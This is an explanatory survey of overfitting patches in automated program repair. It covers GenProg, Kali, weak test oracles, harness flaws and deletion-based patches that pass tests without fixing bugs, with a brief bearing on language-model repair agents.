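# Overfitting patches in automated program repair, and what they imply for behavioral fixes to language models

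## How a repair tool finds and accepts a patch

Automated program repair is a field of software engineering that builds tools to fix faults in programs without a programmer writing the fix. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and changes the source code until the program passes all of them. Researchers call the change a patch. Much of the field grew out of GenProg, a tool for C programs first presented in 2009, and the field now includes language models that repair code in large repositories. Its lasting problem is that programs with accepted patches are often still wrong, even though they pass all their tests. People who work on language models face a similar problem when they judge a fix for an unwanted behavior on the prompts that first exposed the behavior.

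### Tests, oracles and what a suite leaves out

A test runs a program on one chosen input and checks the result. For a program that prints the median of three numbers, a test might use the input 2, 6, 8 and the expected output 6. The program passes if it prints 6 and fails otherwise. A test suite is the collection of tests for a program, and the test harness is the set of scripts that run them and record the results. The oracle is whatever determines the correct output. In this example it is a number that somebody wrote down, but it can also be a formal specification, a trusted reference program, or a person looking at the screen.

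For a repair tool, failing and passing tests do different jobs. The failing tests identify the fault. The passing tests stand for behavior that the patch has to preserve. (Much of the literature calls them negative and positive tests.)

Together, the tests still cover very little of what a program should do. The median program was a homework assignment in an introductory C course, and *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used students' faulty attempts at it to evaluate repair tools. The instructor wrote seven tests for it, while three 32-bit integers can take about 8 × 10^28 combinations of values. To choose the tests, the instructor divided the possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and took one input from each. This is sensible when the code is written by a person trying to compute a median. It protects much less against edits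 from a search procedure, because a mechanically edited program may not treat the inputs within a class alike. A program that always prints the second of its three numbers passes the test above.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by GenProg's developers, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write that tests are partial by nature, and that one can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but not the full, unwritten one. They recall that relying on tests alone was controversial when they started. It is still the norm, because most software has no better specification. Smith and colleagues found that in March 2014, 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian Linux distribution depended on the most popular library for contracts, which are machine-checkable statements of what a piece of code requires and guarantees.

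### The generate-and-validate loop

The largest family of repair tools generates candidate patches and runs the tests on each one, an approach known as generate-and-validate. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with a fault in nullhttpd, a small web server. When a browser sends data to a server in a POST request, it states the length of the data in advance. nullhttpd did not check that number, so an attacker could state a negative length, overflow a block of memory, and crash the server or take control of it. One test sends a malicious request and checks whether the server is still running, and the unmodified program fails it. Another test fetches the front page and compares it with the expected copy. Without the second test, the search could accept a server that ignores every request, because such a server also survives the attack.

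A repair tool first narrows down where the fault might be, a step called fault localization. GenProg does this by recording which statements each test executes. In a simplified version of the nullhttpd code, the ordinary test runs lines 1–12 and 18, while the attack runs lines 1–11 and 13–18. Only the attack runs lines 13–17, so GenProg concentrates its edits there. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes an improved version of the tool, tried on much larger programs. This version gives a statement a weight of 1.0 if only failing tests reach it, 0.1 if both passing and failing tests do, and 0 if no test does. The higher the weight, the more likely the tool is to edit that statement. GenProg's developers do not claim that the method is sophisticated, and they accept that it cannot locate some faults.

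Next the tool generates candidate patches. GenProg can delete a whole statement, insert a copy of another next to it, or swap two (the improved version overwrites a statement with a copy of another instead of swapping). Every inserted statement comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a program with an error in one place often contains correct code for a similar situation somewhere else. This assumption held for nullhttpd, where a different function already checked the stated length, and a copy of that check makes the simplified program pass both tests.

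Even with these restrictions there are far too many candidates to try. By the count of de Souza, Le Goues and Camilo-Junior (2018), in *A Novel Fitness Function for Automated Program Repair*, a program of 100 statements has 2.7 × 10^13 possible patches of three edits. GenProg therefore samples them by genetic programming, a search method modeled loosely on evolution. It keeps a population of 40 edited programs, discards the ones that score badly, recombines the remaining ones in pairs, edits them again at random, and repeats this for up to ten generations. The score, or fitness, of an edited program P is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

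fitness(P) = W_pos × (originally passing tests that P passes) + W_neg × (originally failing tests that P passes)

In the *GenProg* experiments, W_pos was 1 and W_neg was 10. A program that does not compile scores zero. Running thousands of tests on every candidate takes too long, so the improved version scores each candidate on all the failing tests and a small random sample of the passing ones. It then runs the full suite on the highest-scoring candidates.

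The search stops at the first candidate that passes every test. Random editing leaves many unnecessary changes in the patch, so GenProg then removes every edit that isn't needed to pass the tests. It therefore uses the same tests to guide the search, accept the patch and choose which edits to keep, with no independent check at any point.

Chance partly determines which patch a tool finds first. In the larger study, GenProg produced patches for 55 of 105 defects, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time per success. When the experimenters let all ten parallel searches for each defect run to the end instead of stopping at the first success, they collected 318 distinct patches for those 55 defects, nearly six per defect, and the acceptance rule did not distinguish between them. Many were similar, such as patches that put different guards around the same inserted block.

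### What the fitness score can and cannot guide

Genetic search works best when a partial solution scores higher than no solution, so that the search can build on it. Scores based on test counts rarely reward partial solutions this way. The nullhttpd experiment had six ordinary tests and one attack test. With the weights above, the faulty server scores 6 and a server that passes everything scores 16. A candidate with half of the necessary changes still fails the attack test, so it scores at most 6.

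This was the usual situation. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that most of the 105 defects come with a single failing test, so the unpatched program is already only one test short of passing them all. The search then has no intermediate scores to guide it and can easily turn into random sampling. They cite RSRepair, a tool that samples at random and tries only single edits, which reportedly found patches faster than GenProg and in fewer trials.

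Ding, Lyu and colleagues give a small example in *Leveraging Program Invariants to Promote Population Diversity in Search-Based Automatic Program Repair*. A function that should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers returns 0 whenever the first number is 0, instead of returning the second number. The repair takes two edits. One stores the second number as the result, and the other deletes a later line that overwrites the result. Deleting the line alone leaves the function passing exactly the same tests as before, so the score gives the search no basis for keeping this half-finished repair. The score does weed out edits that break something the suite tests.

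Attempts to extract a finer signal have had mixed results. De Souza's group compared the values of variables during each test and reported more repairs with fewer candidates tried. Ding and colleagues rewarded candidates for differing in their internal behavior, and got a more varied population but no statistically significant gain in repairs. Even tools that can combine several edits mostly produce patches equivalent to a single edit, which limits them to faults for which one edit is enough to pass the tests.

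### Synthesis and language models

Synthesis-based repair, also called semantics-based repair, works out what the new code must do before writing it. *SemFix* (Nguyen, Qi and colleagues, 2013) turns the requirement that the repaired code pass the tests into a logical constraint, then searches for an expression that satisfies it. *Automatic Repair of Buggy If Conditions and Missing Preconditions with SMT* (2014) describes Nopol, a tool for faulty if-conditions. Nopol takes each condition that the failing test reaches and forces it to be true, then false, to see whether either makes the test pass. If one does, Nopol runs the whole suite and records the values of the variables at that point, along with the value the condition must have in each test. A constraint solver then looks for a condition that matches all those records. Suppose the condition must be true when a = 5 and b = 3, and false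 when a = 1 and b = 4. Then "a > b" fits, but so do "a > 2" and "b < 4", and the tests don't show which one the programmer meant. The method guarantees only the recorded cases. Where programmers have written contracts, a tool can derive its constraints from those instead and give a much stronger guarantee, but the Debian count suggests that contracts are uncommon. Many synthesis tools can also rewrite only conditions and the right-hand sides of assignments.

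The third family uses neural networks trained on code. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 112 studies, which usually treated repair as translation. The network learns from pairs of faulty and fixed code, then translates new faulty code into a fixed version. Unlike GenProg, it isn't restricted to code already in the program, but the tool still uses the test suite to choose among the candidate patches. More recent systems put a large language model inside an agent, a program that lets the model use tools over many steps. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), such agents can handle the whole process from understanding a bug report to validating the patch. An agent may read through a repository, edit files, run the tests and revise its code when they fail. Often it has a bug report but no test that exposes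 the fault, so it writes one. The oracle for that test is the model's own reading of the report, so a misreading can end up in both the patch and the test meant to check it.

### Reference patches and benchmarks

To compare tools, researchers mostly use faults that developers have already fixed. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues found their 105 defects by searching the histories of open-source programs for revisions that made a program pass tests it had previously failed. Later studies commonly judge a tool's patch by comparing it with the developers' change, which is called the reference patch.

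A patch can differ from the developers' reference fix and still be correct. For a Python defect involving two-digit years, the developers removed 17 lines of processing and a table those lines used. GenProg removed the same 17 lines but left the table in place, empty and harmless. The reference fix can also be wrong. The same paper cites a survey of 2,000 operating system fixes that found between 14 and 24 percent of them incorrect. Some revisions that make a failing test pass are not bug fixes at all. Qi and colleagues examined the 105 defects and concluded that 36 were deliberate changes to what the program was meant to do.

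Five benchmarks recur in research on repair:

- The GenProg C benchmark holds those 105 defects, from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests.
- IntroClass holds 998 faulty student versions of six very small C programs, the median program among them, with two independently built test suites for each program.
- Defects4J is a collection of real faults from open-source Java projects, each with the developers' fix and at least one test that exposes the fault.
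- QuixBugs consists of 40 short classic algorithms in Python and Java, each with a fault on a single line.
- SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks drawn from reported issues in 12 Python repositories, and gives the tool no test that exposes the fault; two subsets, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500), have public leaderboards.

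## Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

Researchers distinguish a patch that passes its tests from one that works. Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible if the patched program produces correct outputs for every input in the test suite. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the word in the same way and calls a patch correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". A patch that is plausible but not correct overfits the tests, to use the term Smith and colleagues took from machine learning.

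### Exact definitions

Let X be the set of inputs that a program should handle. For each input x in X, let R(x) be the set of outputs that the requirement allows. (Often only one output is right, but a requirement can leave room for several.) A test suite T is a finite list of pairs (x, e), each an input with its expected output, and P(x) is the output of the patched program P on x. Then:

- A patch is plausible with respect to T if P(x) = e for every test (x, e) in T.
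- A patch is correct with respect to R if P(x) is in R(x) for every x in X.
- A patch overfits T if it is plausible with respect to T and P(x) is outside R(x) for at least one x in X.

Many real tests check a looser condition than equality, such as only that the program doesn't crash. For those tests, "P(x) = e" becomes "the test's oracle accepts P(x)".

A patch is plausible only relative to a particular test suite. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a patch can be plausible under a benchmark's own tests and fail a broader suite for the same program. If the candidate patches stay the same and the tests give the same result on every run, adding tests can remove patches from the plausible set but never add any. A patch's correctness changes only if the requirement changes, not when tests are added.

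One wrong output shows that a patch is incorrect, but passing tests cannot prove it correct unless they cover every input in X. Smith and colleagues therefore detect overfitting with a second suite that the repair tool never uses. A patch that passes the tool's suite but fails a held-out test has overfitted, provided the held-out test's expected output is right. If the patch passes both suites, it may still be wrong on inputs that neither suite covers.

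A test counts as held out only if neither its content nor its results influenced the patch. The students whose homework Smith and colleagues collected never saw the instructor's tests, but after each submission they learned how many tests their program had passed. They could use that number to revise their programs, so the tests were not held out for them.

A correct patch can also be implausible if a test's expected output is wrong or is only one of several that the requirement allows. Wu and colleagues cite the developers of Agentless, a repair system built on language models, who inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that 10 percent of the issue descriptions left out information a solver needed, such as an exact name or string. A patch could meet every requirement in such a description and still fail the test because it words a message differently.

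A test suite can be weak in its inputs, its oracles (the checks on the program's behavior) or both, and Xiong and colleagues give an example of each from Defects4J. In the example of weak oracles, the drawing method in a Java charting library threw an exception when a chart had no data. jKali, a tool that repairs programs only by removing or skipping code, made the method return immediately, so it no longer drew anything. The relevant tests passed because they checked only for exceptions, and more tests of that kind would have passed too.

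The other example is a method that replaces strings from one list with strings from another, and that crashed when a list contained an empty entry. The right fix skips such entries. Nopol's patch instead skipped a whole loop whenever a parameter called "repeat" was false. That parameter happened to be true in every test that passed before the patch and false in every test that failed, and skipping the loop did not affect the output in the failing tests. The suite needed tests with new inputs to rule out this patch.

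### Two patches for the median program

Smith and colleagues work through one of the student programs that should return the median of three integers. With the variables renamed, the faulty version is:

```
int median(int a, int b, int c) {
    if (a == b || a == c || (b < a && a < c) || (c < a && a < b))
        return a;
    if (b == c || (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a))
        return b;
    if (a < c && c < b)
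        return c;
}
```

The program handles five of the six possible orderings of three different numbers. When b < c < a, the median is c, but no condition matches, so the function ends without returning a value.

The instructor wrote seven black-box tests from the assignment's description, without reference to any code. Smith and colleagues generated six white-box tests by running KLEE on the instructor's own solution. KLEE looks for inputs that together exercise every branch of a program. The faulty program fails one test in each suite, med(2, 0, 1) in the white-box suite and med(8, 2, 6) in the black-box suite. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg the white-box suite and held back the black-box suite.

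Runs with different random seeds produced different patches. One of them changed the beginning of the function to this:

```
    if (a == b || a == c || (c < a && a < b))
        return a;
    if (b < a)
        return c;
```

The patch removes the condition (b < a && a < c) from the first line and adds a check that returns c whenever b is less than a. The rest of the function stays the same. Another patch keeps the existing conditions and ends the function with an "else" branch that also returns c.

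The table compares all three versions on each order of the inputs. The expected output of every test is the median of its three numbers.

| Order of inputs | Median | White-box tests | Black-box tests | Faulty program | Patch with the new check | Patch with the "else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a < b < c | b | (0, 2, 3) | (2, 6, 8) | b | b | b |
| a < c < b | c | (0, 2, 1) | (2, 8, 6) | c | c | c |
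| b < a < c | a | none | (6, 2, 8) | a | c (wrong) | a |
| c < a < b | a | none | (6, 8, 2) | a | a | a |
| b < c < a | c | (2, 0, 1) | (8, 2, 6) | nothing (wrong) | c | c |
| c < b < a | b | none | (8, 6, 2) | b | c (wrong) | b |
| two or three equal | the repeated number | (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) | (9, 9, 9) | right | right | right |

On med(2, 0, 1), none of the conditions in the first line of the patch with the new check holds. Since 0 is less than 2, the new check returns c, which is 1 and correct. The other five white-box tests still pass, so the patch is plausible with respect to that suite. It also repairs the black-box test med(8, 2, 6), where it returns 6, but it breaks two others. Because b is again less than a, it returns 8 instead of 6 on med(6, 2, 8) and 2 instead of 6 on med(8, 6, 2). The faulty program passed six of the seven black-box tests, and the patched program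 passes five.

The faulty program was wrong on about a sixth of its possible inputs, and the patched one is wrong on about a third, since almost all triples of 32-bit integers consist of three different numbers and the six orders are equally common among them. GenProg accepted the patch because the white-box suite covers only three of the six orders, which do not include the two that the patch broke. The other three white-box tests contain repeated numbers, which the equality checks in the first line handle before the function reaches the new code.

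The patch with the "else" appears to be right on every input. Smith and colleagues, however, describe the student's equality checks as incorrect, call the patch a reasonable solution apart from those checks, and conclude that GenProg's solutions overfit. The equality checks do return the right answer, because when two of the three numbers are equal, they are adjacent in sorted order and one of them is the median. When all three numbers differ, the conditions cover five of the six orders. The sixth, b < c < a, reaches the new branch, which correctly returns c. The student later rewrote the function without the equality checks, and that version gives the same output as this patch on every input.

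GenProg thus produced a correct patch and an overfitting patch for the same program from the same suite, and both pass all six tests. The black-box suite distinguishes them, but passing it doesn't prove a patch correct either. A function that returns 9 when a is 9, and 6 otherwise, passes all seven black-box tests and fails all six white-box tests.

### Incomplete fixes and regressions

Xiong and colleagues' phrase "fixes and only fixes" contains two requirements, and a patch can fail either one. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) separate them in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* by dividing the faulty program's inputs into the buggy domain, where its behavior is wrong, and the correct domain, where it is right. A perfect patch corrects the behavior on every input in the buggy domain and breaks it on none in the correct domain. An incomplete fix corrects it on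 only some inputs in the buggy domain. A patch introduces a regression when it breaks the behavior on an input in the correct domain.

From these they define three kinds of overfitting patch:

- An A-overfitting patch is an incomplete fix and causes no regressions.
- A B-overfitting patch repairs the whole buggy domain but causes regressions.
- An AB-overfitting patch is an incomplete fix that also causes regressions.

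In the median program, the buggy domain is every input with b < c < a. The patch with the new check returns c on all of them, so it fixes the original fault. But it breaks every input with b < a < c or c < b < a. By Yu and colleagues' definitions, it is a B-overfitting patch.

Small changes to the example give the other two kinds of overfitting patch. Suppose a patch adds "return 1" at the end of the student's function. The failing white-box test expects 1, so all six white-box tests pass. Only inputs in the buggy domain reach the new line, so the patch doesn't break anything that worked before, but its answer is right only when c is 1. This is an A-overfitting patch, close to what Yu and colleagues describe as the worst case, a patch that works only for the input in the one failing test. On med(8, 2, 6) it returns 1, where the original program returned nothing. Yu and colleagues count such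 an input as changed but not repaired. If the new check in GenProg's overfitting patch returned 1 instead of c, the patch would still pass all six tests but would be AB-overfitting.

Regressions and incomplete fixes need different evidence to detect. In the correct domain, the faulty program already gives the right answers, so a tester can look for regressions by comparing the program's outputs before and after the patch. In the buggy domain, the old answers are wrong, so somebody has to supply the right ones. Yu and colleagues' method, UnsatGuided, adds automatically generated tests to the repair process. It reduced regressions but did little for incomplete fixes.

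### Where correctness is hard to decide

The requirement for the median program fits in one sentence, but most software has no written requirement R. The reference patch is used instead, and a patch is called "correct" if the program behaves the same with it as with the reference patch.

Correct patches can look quite different from the human developers' fixes. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) started with 185 patches for Defects4J faults. Ten repair tools had generated the patches, and the tools' creators had labeled them correct. The researchers excluded two that an earlier study had found to be wrong. They then had undergraduates judge most of the rest, with three assessing each patch, and dropped six more. Of the remaining 177 patches, 132 were identical to the human developers' fixes and 45 were not. Of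 the 45, 33 made a different edit in the same place, two made the same edit in a different place, and ten differed in both respects.

In one of the 33, the developers deleted a conditional block of code. The repair tool SimFix kept the block but added a second condition that can never be true at that point, so the block never runs. In one of the ten, SimFix's edit was 430 lines away from the developers'. The developers reset two values directly, while SimFix inserted a call to an existing method that sets the same values. Someone comparing only the text of the patches with the developers' fixes would reject both.

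People can also misjudge equivalence when they read code. One of the two patches that made the same edit elsewhere fixes a method for adding complex numbers. It adds a check that returns NaN, the marker for an undefined number, when either number is NaN. The developers put the check after a line that throws an exception if the second number is missing, and the tool CapGen put it before that line. Wang and colleagues conclude that the order makes no difference, but it seems to matter when the first number is NaN and the second is missing. The developers' version then throws the exception, while CapGen's returns NaN. Few programs will depend on this difference, but the definition of a correct patch covers every input in the domain.

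The count of 177 also excludes any patch that meets the requirement but behaves differently from the developers' patch, because the study defines "correct" as equivalent to the developers' patch.

Some program behavior is unspecified. The median assignment's one-sentence requirement defines the output for three integers but not for letters. Such inputs can be treated as lying outside X, or R can allow any output for them. Either way, changing the program's behavior on those inputs does not make a patch incorrect. In real software, it is often unclear whether the correct behavior for an input has been specified. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports an inspection of 84 patches for Defects4J faults, in which the experimenters left 12 unjudged because they lacked the necessary expertise in the software's subject. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of language-model patches on SWE-bench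 Verified in which reviewers inspected 77 patches that had behaved differently from the reference patch on some input. The reviewers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and recorded 51 as uncertain. Wu and colleagues argue that evaluations should report uncertain cases separately, since a difference from the reference patch is a reason to look more closely but does not establish an error.

The reference patch may itself be wrong, as the survey of operating system fixes showed. If it gives a wrong output on some input, a correct patch will differ from it there, and a comparison will count the difference against the correct patch. A patch that reproduces the developers' mistake will be labeled "correct". More tests don't help if their expected outputs come from the same reference patch.

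Qi and colleagues found 36 deliberate changes of functionality in the GenProg benchmark, where the original program met the old requirement and the developers then changed the requirement. Under the old requirement, the buggy domain is empty and a patch that introduces the new behavior is a regression, though the same patch may be correct under the new one. The failing tests are a repair tool's only information about the new requirement, so the tool has to infer a whole feature from one or two examples. For other defects in the benchmark, the "corrected" version is an older version of the program, so the reference patch undoes a change. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that whether a patch corrects a defect is sometimes not well defined, but they say the correct behavior was clear for the patches and defects they examined.

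Large programs usually contain more than one fault. Under a strict reading of the definition, a patch to such a program would be incorrect unless it removed all of them. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by treating the faults that the failing tests reveal as a single fault, and the rest of the program as correct. A patch then has to repair the revealed fault and leave everything else unchanged. This rule can still be hard to apply. Wu and colleagues mention a valid patch that triggered an unrelated, previously hidden fault, which made the repaired program violate memory safety. Whether that patch counts as incorrect depends on what its author set out to fix.

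### Statistical overfitting and contamination

In machine learning, a model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new examples from the same source. Smith and colleagues treat the test suite used for repair as the training data and the second suite as the held-out data. The comparison is useful but limited.

Statistical overfitting is judged by average error on new data. An image classifier that mislabels two percent of new pictures may still be good, but a patch is incorrect if it gives a wrong output on even one input in the domain. Tests are also rarely a random sample of the inputs a program will receive. The instructor's inputs and KLEE's were both selected to cover distinct cases. The share of such tests that a program passes therefore doesn't estimate how often it will fail in use, and statistical guarantees that assume random samples don't apply.

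People also explain overfitting differently in machine learning, where they often attribute it to noisy data or an overly flexible model and recommend a simpler one. But all six white-box tests for the median program have the right expected outputs, and the overfitting patch is only a few lines long. In their wider experiments, Smith and colleagues found that reducing patches to the edits needed to pass the tests did not reduce overfitting. A repair tool also starts with a program that already works on most inputs, so an overfitting patch can make it worse, as happened with the median program.

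Contamination is a separate problem for tools that learn from existing code. A benchmark is contaminated for a language model if information about its tasks was available when the model was trained or adapted. Wu and colleagues stress that contamination and overfitting can each occur without the other. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can submit a correct patch, but that patch is poor evidence that the model can repair unfamiliar code. GenProg has no training data to contaminate, yet its patches can still overfit. Both problems can also occur in the same evaluation. If the benchmark's hidden tests were in a model's training data, they may have influenced the patch, in which case they are not really held out.

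The remedies also differ. Overfitting calls for better tests and closer review. To avoid contamination, researchers collect tasks newer than the model's training data, as SWE-bench Goes Live does with recent repository issues, but these tasks can still have weak tests. A lower score on a newer benchmark does not by itself show how much of the earlier score came from memory, because the tasks have also changed.

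## Patches that pass by deleting functionality

A repair tool can make a failing test pass by deleting the code that fails. Qi and colleagues found that such deletions made up most of the apparent successes of three early tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of the 105 defects in their C benchmark. RSRepair, which searches at random, had been tried on 24 of those 55 and had reportedly repaired them all. AE extends GenProg by trying single-edit patches systematically and skipping any that it recognizes as equivalent to one already tested. Its developers reported repairs for 54 of the 105.

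All three teams had published their patches, and GenProg's testing setup was also public, so Qi and colleagues could apply each patch, recompile the program and rerun the tests. They checked whether the patched program gave the right output on every input in the suite, then whether the patch was correct, and finally what the patch did. The table counts defects and patches separately because a tool can produce several patches for one defect.

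| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects tried | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with at least one plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with at least one correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |

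(GenProg's developers counted 318 distinct patches, so the 414 in their archive presumably include repeats. For RSRepair, Qi and colleagues examined only the first five patches for each defect.)

### Tests that checked too little

For at least half of the defects each tool reportedly repaired, none of the examined patches gave correct outputs even on the inputs in the test suite. This was true of 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, 14 of RSRepair's 24 and 27 of AE's 54. The tools had accepted these patches because some tests relied on what Qi and colleagues call a weak proxy, a check that is easier to satisfy than producing correct output. The usual proxy was the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it finishes and that is conventionally 0 if nothing went wrong.

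Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, a library and set of tools for TIFF images, 73 checked only the exit code. A patched tool could write a garbled image and still pass if it exited with 0. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. GenProg had 155 accepted patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave a wrong output on at least one test input. Those 137 passed the tests as written, but they are implausible by Qi and colleagues' definition, which requires correct outputs.

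The problem with PHP was in GenProg's own harness. The program under repair was the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The script that ran the tests and reported their results was also written in PHP, and the harness ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch that damaged the interpreter could therefore also break the script meant to detect the damage. If the script exited with code 0, the harness recorded a pass, even when a test had failed.

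The harness also mishandled crashes. The operating system reports how a program ended as a single number, with one part for crashes and another for the exit code. The harness ignored the crash part and accepted the patch if the exit code was zero, so a patch that made the interpreter crash while running the test script passed. A one-line program that only exits with code 0 would have passed every PHP test.

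GenProg's developers reported repairs for 28 of 44 PHP defects. Only 29 of the 196 patches behind that figure were plausible, and they covered five defects. (The paper gives the total as 167 at one point, but 196 fits its overall counts.) A later release of the benchmark no longer treated crashes as passes, and the reported number of repaired PHP defects fell from 28 to 20. That release still ran the test script on the patched interpreter.

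Wu and colleagues conclude that evaluations have to verify the harness as well as the tests. They recommend keeping the result and log of every test, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test or a misread result for a pass. In the PHP case, running the script on an unpatched copy of the interpreter would have removed its dependence on the patched one.

### What the plausible patches removed

Qi and colleagues then examined the plausible patches in context and found that GenProg had correct patches for two defects, RSRepair for two and AE for three. They supported each judgment that a plausible patch was incorrect with a new test that the patched program fails and the developers' corrected version passes.

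Most of the plausible patches had the same effect as a single deletion, which Qi and colleagues define as removing one statement or block of code, or inserting one "return" or "exit" that skips what follows. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. It wasn't always obvious from the text of a patch, which could contain several edits and still only disable one block. AE's own check for equivalent patches was too shallow to detect this.

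One of the libtiff defects shows how a patch can pass by deleting functionality. Before it reads data from an image, a function in libtiff multiplies the number of items by the width of each item to get the total size in bytes. An attacker can choose values so large that the product exceeds what the computer can store and wraps around to a much smaller number, so the program sets aside too little memory. To prevent this, the function should divide the total by the width and check that the result equals the number of items. For ten items of two bytes each, the total is 20, and 20 / 2 = 10, so the image passes the check. The faulty version instead divided the number of items by the width, got 5, compared that with 20, and rejected a harmless image.

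The developers corrected the division, but the plausible patches from GenProg and AE removed the check. These patches passed because the test suite had an image that the check wrongly rejected but none that it needed to reject. Removing the check reintroduced CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability known from an earlier version of libtiff that lets a remote attacker run arbitrary code. This regression was far more serious than the reported fault that the patches fixed. Similarly, the patches generated for fbc, a compiler, allowed a buffer overflow by removing an overly cautious check that had prevented it.

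In other cases users lost a feature. PHP has a function, fstat, that returns information about an open file or data stream. Programmers can define their own kinds of stream, and fstat should then call their code to get the information. PHP copied the results incorrectly, which corrupted its memory. The developers fixed the copying with one added line. The plausible GenProg and AE patches deleted either the copying or the call to the programmer's code, so fstat no longer did anything useful for such streams. This stopped the memory corruption, and no test checked whether fstat still worked.

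Qi and colleagues describe this as a common pattern. A test exposes a fault in a feature that no other test uses, so the tool can remove the feature without lowering its test score. They also found patches that removed code that releases memory, which fixes some memory errors but usually makes the program use more and more memory as it runs. They concede that human developers sometimes do the same when a memory error is hard to fix, and that an incorrect patch can still help a program keep running. For example, one patch for the web server lighttpd let it start despite an unknown setting in its configuration file.

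The first published GenProg results were no better. Two papers from 2009 reported patches for 11 defects. Nine of the 11 patches were incorrect, and nine deleted functionality. The two correct patches were for demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines. One incorrect patch, for nullhttpd, effectively removed the test for whether a request is a POST request, so the server answered every POST request with an error. It did not add the missing length check, as in the simplified example.

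These findings also explain why GenProg's patches were so much shorter than the developers' fixes, a question raised in earlier papers. The developers wrote more code because fixing the defects required it. An earlier study had found that programmers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues find this less surprising given that most of the patches are deletions, and note that the study doesn't indicate whether any participant thought the patches were wrong.

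### Kali, a tool that can only delete

If most successful patches only delete code, a tool that can do nothing else should succeed about as often. Qi and colleagues built one, called Kali, to find out. (jKali, the Java tool whose patch stopped a chart from being drawn, follows the same design.) Kali makes three kinds of edit:

- It fixes the condition of an "if" statement as true or false, so that the program always takes the same branch.
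- It inserts a "return" before a statement, so that the rest of the function never runs. If the function has to return a number, Kali tries 0 and -1.
- It removes a statement, along with everything nested inside it.

Kali ranks statements by how strongly the tests connect them with the fault and takes the top 500. It tries all changes to conditions first, then inserted returns, then removals, and accepts a patch if the patched program gives correct outputs on the whole test suite. It uses no randomness and does not score partial solutions. With fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, Kali usually found its patches within tens of minutes. It also searched the entire program, whereas GenProg required someone to name the source file to patch.

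On the 105 defects, Kali produced plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for three. The older tools produced plausible patches for 18, 10 and 27 defects and correct patches for two, two and three. RSRepair's figures, however, come from only 24 defects.

Kali is a useful baseline because nobody would expect it to repair much. It can't write new code, copy code from elsewhere, or combine edits. If a tool that can do those things does no better than Kali, the benchmark gives no evidence that the extra abilities help. A similar baseline in machine learning is a classifier that always gives the most common answer. If a trained model is no more accurate than that, its accuracy is not evidence that it has learned anything. On these test suites, a tool can produce plausible patches for 27 of 105 defects by deletion alone, so that result is not evidence of even moderate success at repair.

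The result is less decisive for correct patches because the counts are so small. On this benchmark, GenProg correctly repaired two defects, and Kali and AE repaired three each, though not the same three. AE fixed a PHP fault in reading web addresses by copying a block of code to a second place, where the developers had added equivalent code. Kali found no patch for that fault, but it correctly repaired both of the defects that GenProg did. Both of GenProg's correct repairs deleted the same code that the developers had deleted. One was the Python patch for two-digit years (a deliberate change, not a bug fix), and the other removed an obsolete check in PHP.

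So deletion is sometimes the right repair. Kali's third correct patch is a less obvious example. Some PHP code joined two strings but returned nothing if the first was empty. The developers rewrote the branch for empty strings. Kali made the program always take the other branch, which gives the same result because joining an empty string to a second string leaves the second unchanged.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers use Kali's patches as clues rather than as repairs, since the code that Kali deletes is often close to the fault.

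### Rerunning GenProg with stronger tests

If weak tests let bad patches through, better tests might push the search toward good ones. Qi and colleagues tried this with GenProg. They corrected the PHP harness and changed the 73 weak libtiff scripts to compare image data or other properties of the output. They also added tests that exposed GenProg's plausible but incorrect patches. Then they repeated every run that had ended in an incorrect patch, using the same defect and random seed.

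The first round produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. Qi and colleagues wrote two more tests to expose these patches and ran GenProg again, and this time it produced no patches. The better test suites stopped GenProg from accepting wrong patches but did not lead it to any correct ones.

They offer two possible explanations. One is that GenProg's search space, the set of patches it can construct, contains no correct patch for these defects. SPR, a later tool by two of the same researchers, can construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches are in GenProg's search space. They also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes made by human developers, which found that only 3 to 17 percent could have been built entirely from lines already in the program. The other explanation is that the space contains correct patches but the search can't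 find them, because the score gives it so little guidance.

The SPR count favors the first explanation. GenProg had already repaired two defects correctly, so if only about three were within its reach, even a perfect search would have repaired only about one more. However, the count omits any correct patch that GenProg could construct but SPR could not. The experiment itself can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it covers only GenProg.

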